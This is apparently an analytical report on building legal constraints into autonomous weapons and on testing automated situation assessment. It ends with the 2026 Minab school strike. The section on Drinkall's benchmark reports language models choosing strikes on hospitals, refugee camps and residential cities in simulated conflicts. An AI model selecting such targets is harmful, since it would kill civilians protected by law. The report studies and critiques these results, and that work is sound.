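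For the compound, the prototype would first consider the bomb. Dropping it on the compound would damage the clinic 60 metres away, which a prohibition forbids. Moving the release point 100 metres beyond the compound, away from the clinic, would put the clinic 160 metres from the blast, just outside the 500 feet (about 150 metres) within which the prototype predicts damage to buildings. The patients would still be well within 2,000 feet, so the prototype would add them to its casualty estimate. If the total were too high, it would switch to the Hellfire, whose effects extend only 20 feet and would not reach the clinic.

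Military necessity is a number from 1 to 5. Level 1 allows no collateral damage, level 2 low damage, levels 3 and 4 medium damage, and level 5 high damage. Entering a 5 therefore removes the upper limit, at least in this table, whose values are also hypothetical.

The search also stops at the first weapon whose harm is within the table's limits. It compares release points for that weapon but does not check whether a smaller weapon would have spared more people. Article 57 calls for that comparison too, and a programmer could add it without new data.

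### Two simulated attacks

Both demonstrations that Arkin's group describes in detail use a simulated fixed-wing drone that follows a set flight path and is authorized to attack soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two kill zones. The underlying controller attacks every enemy it identifies, so that the governor has attacks to block.

In the first, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The designers had classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the constraint quoted above is true and the governor suppresses the attack. That prohibition depended only on the place, and would not have applied if the soldiers had been burying someone in an open field.

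In the second scenario, the drone finds a convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and the obligation to engage convoys applies. The search finds a point where the drone can release a GBU-12 bomb without damaging either building, though the bomb may kill the people in the taxi. The governor allows the attack because the table permits low collateral damage at necessity level 2.

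The demonstrations show that the logic runs and can stop or move an attack. They don't test identification, because each begins after the drone has recognised the enemy. People also supplied the map with the type of every landmark, the kill zones, the necessity level and the weapon figures. The software computed the distances, the truth of each constraint and the casualty totals. Neither scenario depends on a report from the Global Information Grid or includes a surrender.

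### Arkin's argument from information

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues that machines could eventually do better than soldiers, partly because robots can integrate more information from more sources, far faster than a person could, before using lethal force. The sources would include remote sensors and human intelligence. A patrol leader outside the compound has a few seconds, his own eyes and a radio. In the same time, software could check the drone's tracks, a register of hospitals and the last patrol's report on who lives there.

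Two of Arkin's other reasons strengthen this one. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire and wait for another report when a soldier might have to shoot. It also need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to ignore or distort information that contradicts what they expect. Arkin suggests this may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The crew misread information they already had, so getting more reports faster might not have helped them, but software that weighed every report by fixed rules might have.

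In the governor, another report of a clinic can only add a reason to refuse an attack, so extra sources make the weapon more cautious in applying the prohibitions. However, another report that a man is a fighter can raise the certainty of that identification above the threshold and permit an attack. Speed helps in both cases, but the second also needs software that can tell a new sighting from a copy of an earlier report. The information argument is therefore strongest for a weapon that uses the extra sources to look for reasons to hold fire.

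It also assumes that the information exists somewhere. A faster system still can't find a clinic that nobody has entered in its data, and Arkin lists algorithms that can tell combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems remaining". Much of his evidence about human soldiers concerns their attitudes and conduct rather than what they know. In a survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office, about 10 per cent reported mistreating non-combatants, and 17 per cent agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. A veto could prevent some of the resulting crimes even with modest data, for instance when an angry soldier aims at someone the system has already recorded as a prisoner. That is a good argument for a governor, but it doesn't show that the governor would have more information than the soldier.

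Arkin repeated the argument in a collection of essays from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017). He described ethical autonomy as in the very early stages of basic research and said its use on the battlefield was "likely a decade or two away".

### Scoring a weapon's readiness

Arkin, Wagner and colleagues later returned to the convoy scenario in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which proposes a way to score how ready a weapon is to comply with the law. Two of the four authors work for Lockheed Martin, and the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded the work. The paper is about testing and does not change the governor's logic.

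The weapon gets a number for each of the Defense Department's five principles of responsible AI. Zero means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers stand for percentage improvements on that minimum. A letter after the number can mark ethical abilities beyond what the law requires, such as further reducing civilian harm.

The numbers come from an "ethics knowledge graph", which starts with the claim that the weapon acts ethically and breaks it into smaller claims until test data can support each one. The graph is structured like an ontology, but its entries are claims about a weapon rather than the men, trucks and clinics found in an ontology of situations.

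Evaluators first score the difficulty of the mission and use design and test documents to score the capability of the weapon. They then run many variations of the mission in a simulator and score what the weapon does. "Test ports" let them see what it sensed, how it interpreted the context and how it reasoned about the attack. If it hits the apartment building, they can see whether it failed to detect the building or applied the rule wrongly. The 2009 demonstrations provided no way to tell these two failures apart.

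Arkin and colleagues give no scores, and they label the graph as under development. Their example again begins with a drone that has already identified the convoy. The apartment building, "heavily populated" in the 2009 version, is now "potentially heavily populated", which is closer to what a drone would know. Researchers can score that uncertainty in a simulator because its programmers decide how many people are inside, but the results apply to a real street only to the extent that the simulated sensors make the same mistakes as real ones.

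### Legal tests in a targeting cycle

Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, began with the procedure that commanders already follow, whereas Arkin's group began with a robot and added law to it. American and NATO forces choose targets in a cycle of six steps: they analyse the goal, analyse possible targets, compare weapons, assign a weapon, carry out the attack and assess the result. Commanders make legal checks at particular steps. At the second, they verify that the target is lawful and choose among similar targets. At the third, they apply the proportionality rule, look for ways to reduce harm and rule out illegal weapons. They repeat the checks in more detail until the weapon is released.

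The unit that the framework tests is a "decision", a combination of target, weapon and method of delivery. Each has an expected military advantage (MA) and an expected incidental harm to civilians (IH). In simplified notation, the three main tests of 2022 are:

`choice of target: if MA(x) ≈ MA(y) and IH(x) < IH(y), choose x`

`proportionality: x is legal if IH(x) / MA(x) ≤ p`

`minimisation: choose the x with the lowest IH(x) / MA(x)`

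Here p is the ratio of harm to advantage above which harm is excessive. Suppose, with invented scores, that a missile on the compound has an advantage of 6 and a harm of 2, a ratio of 0.33, while a bomb has an advantage of 9 and a harm of 18, a ratio of 2. If p is 1, the missile is legal and the bomb is not. The framework's designers give no value for p, so somebody would have to choose one.

In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) describe thirteen modules that process data to decide which attacks to veto. The first takes in intelligence and the general state of operations and lists the possible attacks. The distinction module removes those aimed at unlawful targets, such as civilian infrastructure or people who are out of the fight. Another module predicts the possible results of each remaining attack and their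 probabilities, and another scores each result for military advantage and civilian well-being. The software then multiplies each score by the probability of that result and adds the products to get an expected value.

The software then runs the legal tests in parallel with a check on weapons treaties and a check that the attack achieves the minimum the commander asked for. An attack must pass all of them. If several attacks pass, the software ranks them by military advantage, and if none passes, there is no attack. The designers allow neural networks in the first half, where the software works out what might happen, but want explicit rules in the second half so that a reviewer can see which test an attack failed.

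The commander can delegate any of these tests and keep the rest, for example by leaving only harm reduction to a drone. The commander remains responsible for the result.

Most of the difficulty is in distinguishing military targets from civilians and civilian objects. Zurek and colleagues take the distinction module as "granted", though they note that it would need sophisticated recognition software. They expect telling military aircraft from civil ones to be easier than recognising a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities. The 2022 list of modules had no distinction module.

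People supply the scores, either by writing a formula or by scoring many possible results so that a program can learn to score new ones. Labellers can easily agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten. Zurek and colleagues admit that it is less clear how labellers would compare the loss of a museum with the loss of an occupied hotel, and they call this valuation the key difficulty of the design.

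The prediction module also needs a probability cut-off, because it leaves out outcomes without a "reasonable chance" of happening. Suppose a strike on the compound has a 25 per cent chance of hurting two neighbours and a 5 per cent chance of hurting twenty people in the clinic. The expected harm is 0.25 × 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.5 people. With a cut-off of 6 per cent, the module would leave out the clinic and calculate an expected harm of 0.5 people.

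### Errors in the printed rules

Since the legal tests are explicit, a reader can check them by hand, and the 2023 version has problems. It replaces harm with a score for civilians' well-being, "Civ", which falls as harm rises, and prints the proportionality test as:

`MA(x) ≤ p × Civ(x)`

If p is 1 and Civ is 5, an attack with an advantage of 4 passes, while one that does the same harm for an advantage of 9 fails. This is the reverse of both the 2022 test and the law, under which a greater advantage can justify more harm. The reversal looks like a mistake, because the minimisation test in the same paper multiplies the two scores, which is consistent with the 2022 ratio.

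Averaging the new score causes another problem if Civ is literally "inversely proportional" to harm, as the paper describes it. An attack that will certainly hurt two people has a Civ of 1/2. An attack that is equally likely to hurt one person or nineteen has an average Civ of (1 + 1/19) / 2, or about 0.53, so it counts as slightly better for civilians although it would hurt ten people on average.

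Running the tests side by side can also rule out every option. The minimisation test passes only the attack with the best ratio. If that attack is too small to meet the commander's minimum advantage, it fails the commander's test, while every other attack fails minimisation. The software would then report that no lawful attack achieves the goal, even if a somewhat larger one would be lawful. Applying the commander's minimum first would prevent this.

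All three faults are easy to fix, and an outsider can find them with pencil and paper, which supports the designers' case for keeping the legal tests out of a neural network. The same kind of check would not reveal that a program trained on people's labels undervalues clinics. A companion paper, *Can a Military Autonomous Device Follow International Humanitarian Law?* (2022), reports an experimental verification of a system for controlling compliance. In 2023 the group still listed experiments on obtaining the scoring functions as future work.

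### Checking the mission before launch

While the governor checks an attack that the robot is about to make, researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School, who have spent decades on robot submarines, check the mission plan before the vehicle leaves. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes their software, which is modelled on a ship's crew. The lowest level carries out orders such as setting a rudder angle, the middle level handles tasks such as searching an area, and the top level does the captain's work, including most ethical control.

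A planner writes the mission in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, a structured text format, as a set of goals with branches between them. Each goal has three possible exits: it succeeds, it fails for good, or the vehicle recognises that continuing would break a constraint. The third exit is separate because it usually leads somewhere else. A drone with a failing engine should go home, whereas one that notices a clinic might stay and call the commander. A planner can also make the drone consult a human commander before any use of lethal force. For the compound, a mission might run:

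`1 fly to compound → 2 film courtyard → 3 ask commander → 4 strike → 5 return`

Software translates the mission into the Mission Execution Ontology, which is written in OWL. Two of its relations link vehicles to the plan. A vehicle "can execute" a goal, and it "can identify" a constraint, meaning that it can recognise when it is about to break it. Somebody would have to enter statements such as:

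`drone_1 canExecute strike_compound`

`drone_1 canIdentify protected_site_within_100m`

Queries can then prove that the assigned vehicles can complete the goals, that the mission could succeed by at least one route, and that no vehicle breaks a constraint on any route. For a mission with many vehicles and branches, this could catch errors that a tired planner would miss, such as giving the strike to a second drone that nobody has recorded as able to detect protected sites.

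The proof assumes that the entries are correct. If somebody has entered that drone_1 can identify protected sites, the query succeeds even if the drone's camera cannot tell a clinic from a shop. "Can identify" is also a yes-or-no relation, so a drone that notices nine clinics in ten gets the same entry as one that notices half. The ontology does not define when a goal is complete or a constraint is about to be broken, so developers must specify those conditions separately. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a robot can interpret its situation well enough to recognise an imminent breach.

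The assumption is reasonable for some constraints. Arkin's essay for UNODA describes tests in which an undersea vehicle had to search an area while staying out of off-limits regions. To do this, the vehicle needs a chart with the regions marked and a good estimate of its own position, both of which navigators have long been able to supply. A constraint against attacking wounded people depends on something much harder to sense, but the ontology represents both constraints in the same way.

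One advantage of the design is that it records each of these assumptions separately. Brutzman and colleagues want every robotic failure to be traceable to a person, and a reviewer could demand test results for each "can identify" entry before approving the mission. The reviewer would also need to know how the query treats a missing entry. OWL can infer entities that nobody recorded, as with the medical unit's commander. This has caused the developers trouble, and they are exploring SHACL as a replacement.

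### What each design has to be given

In the table below, "assumed" means the designers rely on a component they did not build, "entered" means people supply the fact, and "computed" means the software works it out from other entries.

| Fact the rules need | Ethical governor | Zurek and colleagues | Mission Execution Ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Status of each person | Assumed: class and certainty from perception | Assumed: distinction module | Assumed, if a constraint mentions it |
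| 2. Current conduct | No separate entry | Assumed: distinction module | Assumed, if a constraint mentions it |
| 3. Surrender or injury | Assumed, with a branch in the algorithm | Assumed: distinction module | Assumed, if a constraint mentions it |
| 4. Use of each object | Target type assumed, landmarks entered | Assumed: distinction module | Assumed, with off-limits areas entered |
| 5. Civilians present | Set by the scenario in the demonstrations | Assumed: intelligence | Assumed, if a constraint mentions it |
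| 6. Expected harm | Computed from hypothetical weapon figures | Computed from predictions and people's scores | Outside the model |
| 7. Expected advantage | Entered as a level from 1 to 5 | Computed from predictions and people's scores | Outside the model |
| 8. Alternatives | Computed: weapons and release points | Computed: targets, weapons and delivery | Entered: branches of the mission |
| 9. Age and source of each fact | Assertions recomputed for each proposed attack, no source described | Repeated when intelligence changes, no source described | None described |

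The last row is the easiest to improve. The reporting fields in the specification built on JC3IEDM already existed in 2009, the year of the governor's prototype, and any of the three designs could read them. The governor's constraints have a field for their origin, so an operator can look up which treaty rule stopped an attack, but not which report the information about a hospital came from.

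## How well does automated situation assessment do in tests?

All three designs assume that other software has already described the scene correctly. Testers can check such software only where they know the right answer, called ground truth, which is much easier to get for a position than for a situation.

To test a tracker, engineers can put a satellite-navigation receiver in a pickup, drive it past the sensors and compare the receiver's position with the tracker's. An afternoon of driving yields thousands of comparisons. Engineers can also check whether the tracker's error estimates are accurate. If the estimated typical error is 8.9 metres and the errors follow a bell curve, the true position should be within 8.9 metres of the tracker's position, measured along one direction, about 68 per cent of the time.

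Automated situation assessment is hard to test because sensors can't directly detect that men are a mortar crew or have hostile intent. To learn the true answer, somebody has to enter the compound, or an army has to stage the scene with role players. Suppose a program gives a probability of 0.73 that the men at a compound plan an attack. To check that figure, testers would need many compounds with the same score, and about 73 in every hundred should hold attackers if the figure is accurate. With a hundred cases, chance alone could move the count by nine in either direction. Troops also mostly search compounds they already suspect, so the cases with a known answer are not typical.

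Predictions are also hard to check because people act on them. If a ship's crew shoots down an aircraft that the software rated as a threat, nobody learns whether the aircraft would have attacked.

### Two retrospectives, fifteen years apart

In 2008, Kadar and colleagues, a panel of eight specialists, reviewed at least ten years of attempts to build levels 2 and 3, situation and threat assessment. They noted that the interactions between levels were unexplored, and listed open questions about how such systems should represent knowledge and reason with it under uncertainty. Representing knowledge and reasoning with it are the central tasks of both levels, so the panel was describing a field that had working prototypes but no settled method.

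In a machine learning article in the 2023 anniversary issue of the ISIF magazine, Lyudmila Mihaylova and Wolfgang Koch write that well-established tracking methods have reached "a high level of maturity", but that using deep learning to fuse different types of sensor data, for detecting and tracking objects, is still an open research area. They also warn that learned methods can fail when the light or weather changes, or when an opponent alters the data to mislead them. A tracker may therefore follow the pickup reliably while the classifier that labels the tube is much less dependable.

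For the higher levels of fusion, Paulo Costa, a designer of PR-OWL, and Anne-Laure Jousselme report in the same issue that researchers do not agree on which theory of uncertainty to use, which criteria to use in judging how a system handles uncertainty, or how to measure those criteria. Combining sensor data with human reports still relied heavily on people. Jesus García and Lauro Snidaro add that fusion systems made limited use of context, such as the surroundings or the time of day, and that developers usually gathered this knowledge ad hoc for a single application.

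Researchers made these judgements about their own field and have some interest in finding that more research is needed, but they had the same interest when they judged tracking a success.

### Five experts and one car bomb

A 2010 experiment shows why agreement has been hard to reach. Organisers of a forum at the fusion society's conference in Edinburgh gave five scientists the same scenario, surveillance for a vehicle carrying a bomb, and each defended a different approach. One used Bayesian probability, and three used versions of belief-function theory, which lets a system leave part of its belief unassigned when evidence is missing. The fifth represented human intelligence work.

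A later analysis by Jousselme and Patrick Maupin found that the answers depended on each expert's personal choices in modelling the scenario as well as on the theory. In the invented compound, for example, the probability of hostile intent is 0.57 if the modeller leaves out the road by which the truck arrived and 0.73 if she includes it, even though she uses Bayes' rule correctly in both cases.

The fusion society set up a working group in 2012 to standardize such comparisons. The group's main product is the Uncertainty Representation and Reasoning Evaluation Framework (URREF), which consists of an ontology of evaluation terms, procedures, datasets and worked applications. Evaluators who use it must state the source of a system's uncertainty. At the compound, the exact length of the tube is uncertain because the footage is blurred, while the men's purpose is uncertain because they haven't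 been questioned. A better camera would reduce the uncertainty about length but might not reduce the uncertainty about purpose. Evaluators must also distinguish probabilities derived from data from those based on someone's judgement.

The group has worked mainly on three cases: harbour surveillance, patrols against rhino poachers, and cyber threats. After roughly 150 meetings and more than 70 conference papers, Costa and Jousselme write in ISIF's magazine that URREF is a strong step towards unbiased evaluation but does not remove all subjectivity. They stress that it cannot be applied directly to a system the way test software can. A legal reviewer could use URREF's terms to question a supplier about that 0.73, but URREF contains no figure for how often any system describes a scene correctly.

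### Simulated aircraft and simulated ships

Air defence has the best-developed tests of threat evaluation. In *A Bayesian network approach to threat evaluation*, Johansson and Falkman (2008) reviewed the parameters and algorithms that other researchers had proposed, built a Bayesian network based on that review, and analysed it on a synthetic air-defence scenario. They also compared such networks with fuzzy rules, which allow a condition such as "the aircraft is close" to be partly true. They found advantages and drawbacks in both and suggested combining them.

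Testers can use a synthetic scenario to check whether a threat value rises when an aircraft turns towards the defended site, but not to measure how often real aircraft that make such a turn are attacking, because the scenario's writers decide which aircraft attack. *Evaluating the Performance of TEWA Systems*, a thesis on threat evaluation and weapon allocation, calls inferring whether a target is hostile "far from a trivial task".

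There is also no true threat value to compare with the program's output. Commanders use threat values to allocate weapons, so Johansson and Falkman (2008), in *A survivability-based testbed for comparing threat evaluation algorithms*, used a survivability score that measures how well the defended sites survive simulated attacks.

In the earlier air-defence example, the first aircraft would pass the site sooner, but the second would pass much closer. Suppose the defenders have one missile, which they fire at the top-ranked threat, and the scenario's author has made the second aircraft the bomber. If the algorithm ranks by time, the missile goes to the first aircraft and the site is lost, but if it ranks by distance, the missile goes to the bomber and the site survives. The share of sites that survive over many simulated raids can be used to compare algorithms whose threat values are on different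 scales.

For weapon constraints, the score has a serious gap if it counts only what survives. If the defenders have two missiles and the first aircraft is an airliner, an algorithm that shoots down both aircraft gets full marks, because the site survives. To test distinction, the designer would have to include harmless aircraft and subtract points for each one shot down. Someone would also have to decide how to weigh the loss of a radar site against the loss of airliners, which is close to the valuation problem that Zurek and colleagues called the key difficulty of their design.

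Developers also choose the mix of hostile and harmless cases, which strongly affects how good an alarm looks. Suppose a program flags 90 per cent of attackers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless aircraft.

| Share of aircraft that are attackers | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in a busy exercise | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000, as on a quiet coast | 0.9% |

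The program is the same in all three rows. A test report that gave only the first figure would badly mislead the commander on the quiet coast.

The DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, applied an evidential network, a belief-function relative of the Bayesian network, to threats against warships. Other researchers had previously used the algorithm only for threats in the air. The DST Group wanted a decision aid that would rank threats in real time alongside the operator's own ranking, but its report concludes that the software needs further development.

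PROGNOS, a project at Costa's university, George Mason, applied PR-OWL to naval situation assessment to pick out suspicious ships. Its developers relied on simulated ship traffic to test it. Simulation supplies the correct answer for every ship, including those the program did not flag, whereas a patrol at sea boards a few ships and never learns about most of the others. But a developer who writes both the probabilistic ontology and the simulated smugglers may give the smugglers the same habits that the ontology is designed to detect. Having someone else write the scenarios would reduce that risk, and using recorded traffic with boarding results would reduce it further.

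Armed forces rarely publish performance figures for systems in service, so the published record may understate what some of these systems can do. Outside reviewers cannot confirm this from the record itself.

### An offline model takes a doctrine test

The 2008 researchers had to write rules or probability tables by hand for each kind of scene. A large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, can process an officer's free-form summary without these. Vision-language models also accept images, so in principle one could process both the summary and the drone footage and describe the scene in the terms that a constraint needs.

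Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built an assistant for Brazilian Air Force image analysts who identify radars, antennas and command posts in reconnaissance pictures. It runs on a laptop without an internet connection because analysts are not allowed to send classified images over outside networks. When an analyst asks a question, the software searches the air force's technical manual, selects up to five relevant passages, passes them to a language model and instructs it to cite its sources. A separate vision-language model handles uploaded images.

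The team compared this system with four trained analysts on ten multiple-choice questions about electromagnetic waves and antennas, the fundamentals behind the manual. Three analysts answered all ten correctly, and the fourth analyst and the system each answered eight correctly. The system therefore equalled the lowest analyst's score and fell below the analysts' average of 9.5, although the paper's summary says that it matched the human score. With only ten questions, a score of eight is compatible with a true success rate from about 44 to 97 per cent.

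The time saving also depends on the prompt. When the prompt asked only for the letter of the answer, the system finished in 7.1 minutes, against an average of 26.5 for the analysts. When it also asked for a short justification, which Dantas and colleagues consider essential for auditing, the same model took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst. The 7.1-minute result came from one of six combinations of model and prompt that they ran on the same ten questions, and the weakest scored five.

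None of this work tested scene assessment. The four analysts each wrote a target report from a reconnaissance image, but the researchers measured how hard the analysts found the work and did not score the reports for accuracy. The analysts rated its mental demand at 6 out of 7. In the next phase, the same analysts will write reports with the assistant's help, and the team will measure their workload, their trust in the system and their willingness to adopt it. The team also plans automatic checks that answers stay faithful to the manual. An answer could pass these checks and still misread the image, for instance by correctly quoting the manual's description of a radar that isn't there.

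The team says its purpose is to help analysts find doctrine, not to automate target recognition, so it has not failed at something it set out to do. It also cites Gabriel Dietzsch and Elcio Shiguemori's 2026 evaluation of multimodal models that monitor suspicious air traffic. According to Dantas and colleagues, that evaluation indicates that such models can make overconfident errors and offer poorly supported interpretations. These faults would matter more to a weapon constraint than a modest loss of accuracy, because a constraint can send a doubtful identification to a person only if the model flags it as uncertain.

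Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, worked more informally, asking Microsoft Copilot about possible uses. They also had it summarise a handbook, a passage from a handbook and a mission report, and found that the summaries kept the essential points. When they repeated one conversation on another day, the list of suggested uses changed for no apparent reason.

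Copilot's answers about situation awareness became more cautious with extended prompting. They suggested using language models for long-term analysis rather than for live events that need immediate judgement, partly because of processing delays. A model's account of its own abilities is weak evidence, since it mostly reflects what people had written before its training ended, in this case October 2023. The summaries are better evidence, but summarising a mission report is a different task from checking whether it is true.

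### Choosing targets from a labelled list

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes a benchmark that comes closer to the law. It tested three commercial language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1) in simulated air conflicts. In each simulation, one model controlled all six invented nations. On each of 14 turns, each nation could take up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from sending messages to launching strikes. Each model ran 30 simulations, ten in each of three regions.

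Fifteen of the thirty actions were strikes. Five were on military targets such as an airbase, five on targets with both military and civilian uses such as a railway station, and five on civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Drinkall counted every strike on the civilian targets as a breach of distinction.

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
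|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

A simulation offered up to 252 choices, so civilian strikes made up at most about 1.4 per cent of them, even for LLaMA-3.1. Picking at random from the list would have produced 42 civilian strikes per simulation. The models therefore responded to the difference between a hospital and an airbase, but not reliably enough to be left to choose targets. The differences between models also matter, though some are uncertain with only 30 simulations each. For the number of civilian strikes, only the difference between Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

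The benchmark also gave each civilian or dual-use target a fixed casualty value, the average number of deaths in three past strikes on similar targets in a database of armed conflicts. A bridge counted as 5 deaths, a hospital as 210 and a residential city as 221. The average value for the strikes that the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so the models moved towards more harmful targets as the conflict went on.

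These values are much cruder than the estimate the law requires. A hospital counts as 210 deaths at any hour, with any weapon, and with or without a warning. Strikes on military targets have no casualty value, so workers in a weapons factory aren't counted. The benchmark also doesn't score military advantage, so it measures tolerance of harm, not proportionality. The airport is a doubtful case too, because under Article 52 an attacker could treat an airport as a military objective while an army was using it for military action.

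Despite the "fog of war" in the title, the simulations leave out uncertainty about information, as Drinkall acknowledges. The models did not have to work out that a building was a hospital, because it was labelled as one in the list. The results therefore concern what a model does with correct facts, which is the job of the constraint rather than of situation assessment. They support using a separate veto like Arkin's, since a rule that blocked every action labelled "hospital" or "refugee camp" would have stopped those strikes whichever model was choosing.

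A different test, which Drinkall attributes to Mavi and colleagues, gave models unlawful targeting orders and counted refusals. It also measures obedience to rules, and the orders were already unlawful when the models received them.

The benchmark's rates are hard to interpret for several reasons. Half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and the scenario and prompt wording came from the same study. No human officers played the same simulations, so nobody knows whether the models did worse than people would have. Companies have since replaced all three models with more capable ones, and the rates cannot be carried over to those.

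### What the tests establish

In the table, "simulation only" means that the published evidence comes from invented scenes. It does not mean that the function fails elsewhere.

| Function | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle's position and motion | Mature methods, and ground truth from instruments | Proven, with limits in crowded scenes and under deception |
| Ranking aircraft by threat | Johansson and Falkman: synthetic scenario and testbed | Simulation only |
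| Ranking threats to a warship | DST Group: prototype network | Prototype in need of further development |
| Picking out suspicious ships | PROGNOS: simulated traffic | Simulation only |
| Answering questions about doctrine | Dantas and colleagues: ten questions, four analysts | Promising, on a very small sample |
| Choosing among targets whose type is given | Drinkall: 90 simulated crises | Simulation only, with frequent breaches |
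| Describing a real scene from images and reports | None of these studies scored it | Untested |
| Inferring the intent of people on the ground | None of these studies scored it | Untested |

At the compound, a constraint would rely most on the functions at the bottom of the table. The order also follows how easily testers can obtain ground truth, so the untested rows are hard to interpret. Programs may infer intent poorly, or better than anyone has been able to demonstrate.

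None of these tests scored a program's output on any of the nine facts that the legal rules require against a real scene. The threat evaluators estimate danger, but a lawful target need not be dangerous, and a protected civilian may be. The Brazilian analysts' work bears on the fourth fact, the use of objects, because recognising a radar helps to establish that a site is military, but the scored questions were about how radars work. Drinkall's simulations include a form of the fourth fact and of the sixth, expected harm, but supply both to the model as inputs. No test required a program to determine whether a person was a civilian, was taking a direct part in hostilities or was surrendering.

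Such a test is possible, at least for surrender, since soldiers can act it out in front of a drone. The number of trials depends on the claim. Suppose that a developer says the software misses fewer than one surrender in a hundred. If the true rate of misses were exactly one in a hundred, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials would be:

`0.99ⁿ`

To show with the usual 95 per cent confidence that a system misses fewer than 1 per cent of surrenders, testers would need 299 staged surrenders without a miss, or 473 if they allowed one. These numbers cover one set of conditions. Making the same claim separately for daylight, darkness, rain, wounded men and groups would take about 1,500 staged surrenders.

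A program that labelled everybody as surrendering would pass all of these trials. To catch this, the testers would also have to film people who are not surrendering, especially soldiers who put down a rifle to eat, climb a wall or help a friend.

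## What has happened when strikes relied on fused data?

After a strike, investigators can sometimes establish who and what was at the target and compare this with the records that led to the attack. Tests of situation assessment mostly lack such ground truth. Few of these comparisons become public, and nearly all that do concern mistakes, so they show how attacks based on fused data go wrong but not how often.

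### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Amnesty International put the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 teachers, according to Straight Arrow News.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside its perimeter. Military Times reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) that Amnesty's analysis of satellite images shows a wall separating the two was built between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website. But the American target database, which drew on the MIDB and MARS records of fixed sites,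 still listed the building as military.

At least one American intelligence analyst noticed the change while examining possible targets in 2019 and remarked on it in a digital tool, people familiar with the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). The tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops targets. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database.

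*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a July CNN report of a further failure. The Pentagon's target-development software had alerts for entries that analysts needed to verify again, and senior commanders approved targets despite them. Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed sites until last. That order makes sense if the main worry is that a target has moved, but a building's use can change even though its location doesn't.

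Staff also had only days to assess more than 1,000 targets, according to Bloomberg's account of the investigation, which The New Indian Express summarised in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The school passed reviews by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, who remained highly confident throughout that it was a military site. Their agreement added little evidence if they all relied on the same entry, because counting each approval separately would be double counting, as it is with copied reports.

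US Central Command, which ran the operation, had a team to look for risks to civilians, but the Pentagon had cut it from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. A reviewer who started by asking where the neighbourhood's children went to school might have found the website.

### What officials have confirmed

Almost everything known about the database comes from unnamed sources. On the record, the Pentagon says only that the investigation continues. A White House official told CNN that the United States "does not target civilians", which does not rule out a mistake. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the school was on an active IRGC missile base, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş*. The satellite images contradict him if he meant that the school was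 inside the base's perimeter.

President Trump has said that old intelligence or an American mistake may have led to the strike, but that he doubts any report can be conclusive. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that Trump also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated.

The satellite images support the unnamed officials' central claim that the entry was out of date. They can't confirm the 2019 remark or show why commanders approved the target. Several articles repeat either Bloomberg's reporting or CNN's, so there is less independent evidence than the number of articles suggests.

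An Air Force general from outside Central Command submitted the investigation's findings in April. In mid-October Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The report seems to have remained unpublished after the elections. On 22 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik covered Iran's lawsuits over the strike in *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) without mentioning any Pentagon findings, though one article's omission is weak evidence. Sputnik did cite a UN fact-finding mission, which in September found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by failing to take feasible precautions to verify the target.

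To learn from such errors, the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the relevant images and other intelligence after a notable strike. Cohen's sources say that nobody had ordered this review by early July. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. The sources also say that Central Command restricted the results of its interviews to a handful of officers while it was still launching strikes. Staff who were choosing further targets may therefore not have learned which kinds of entry had failed.

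### What staff expected of Maven

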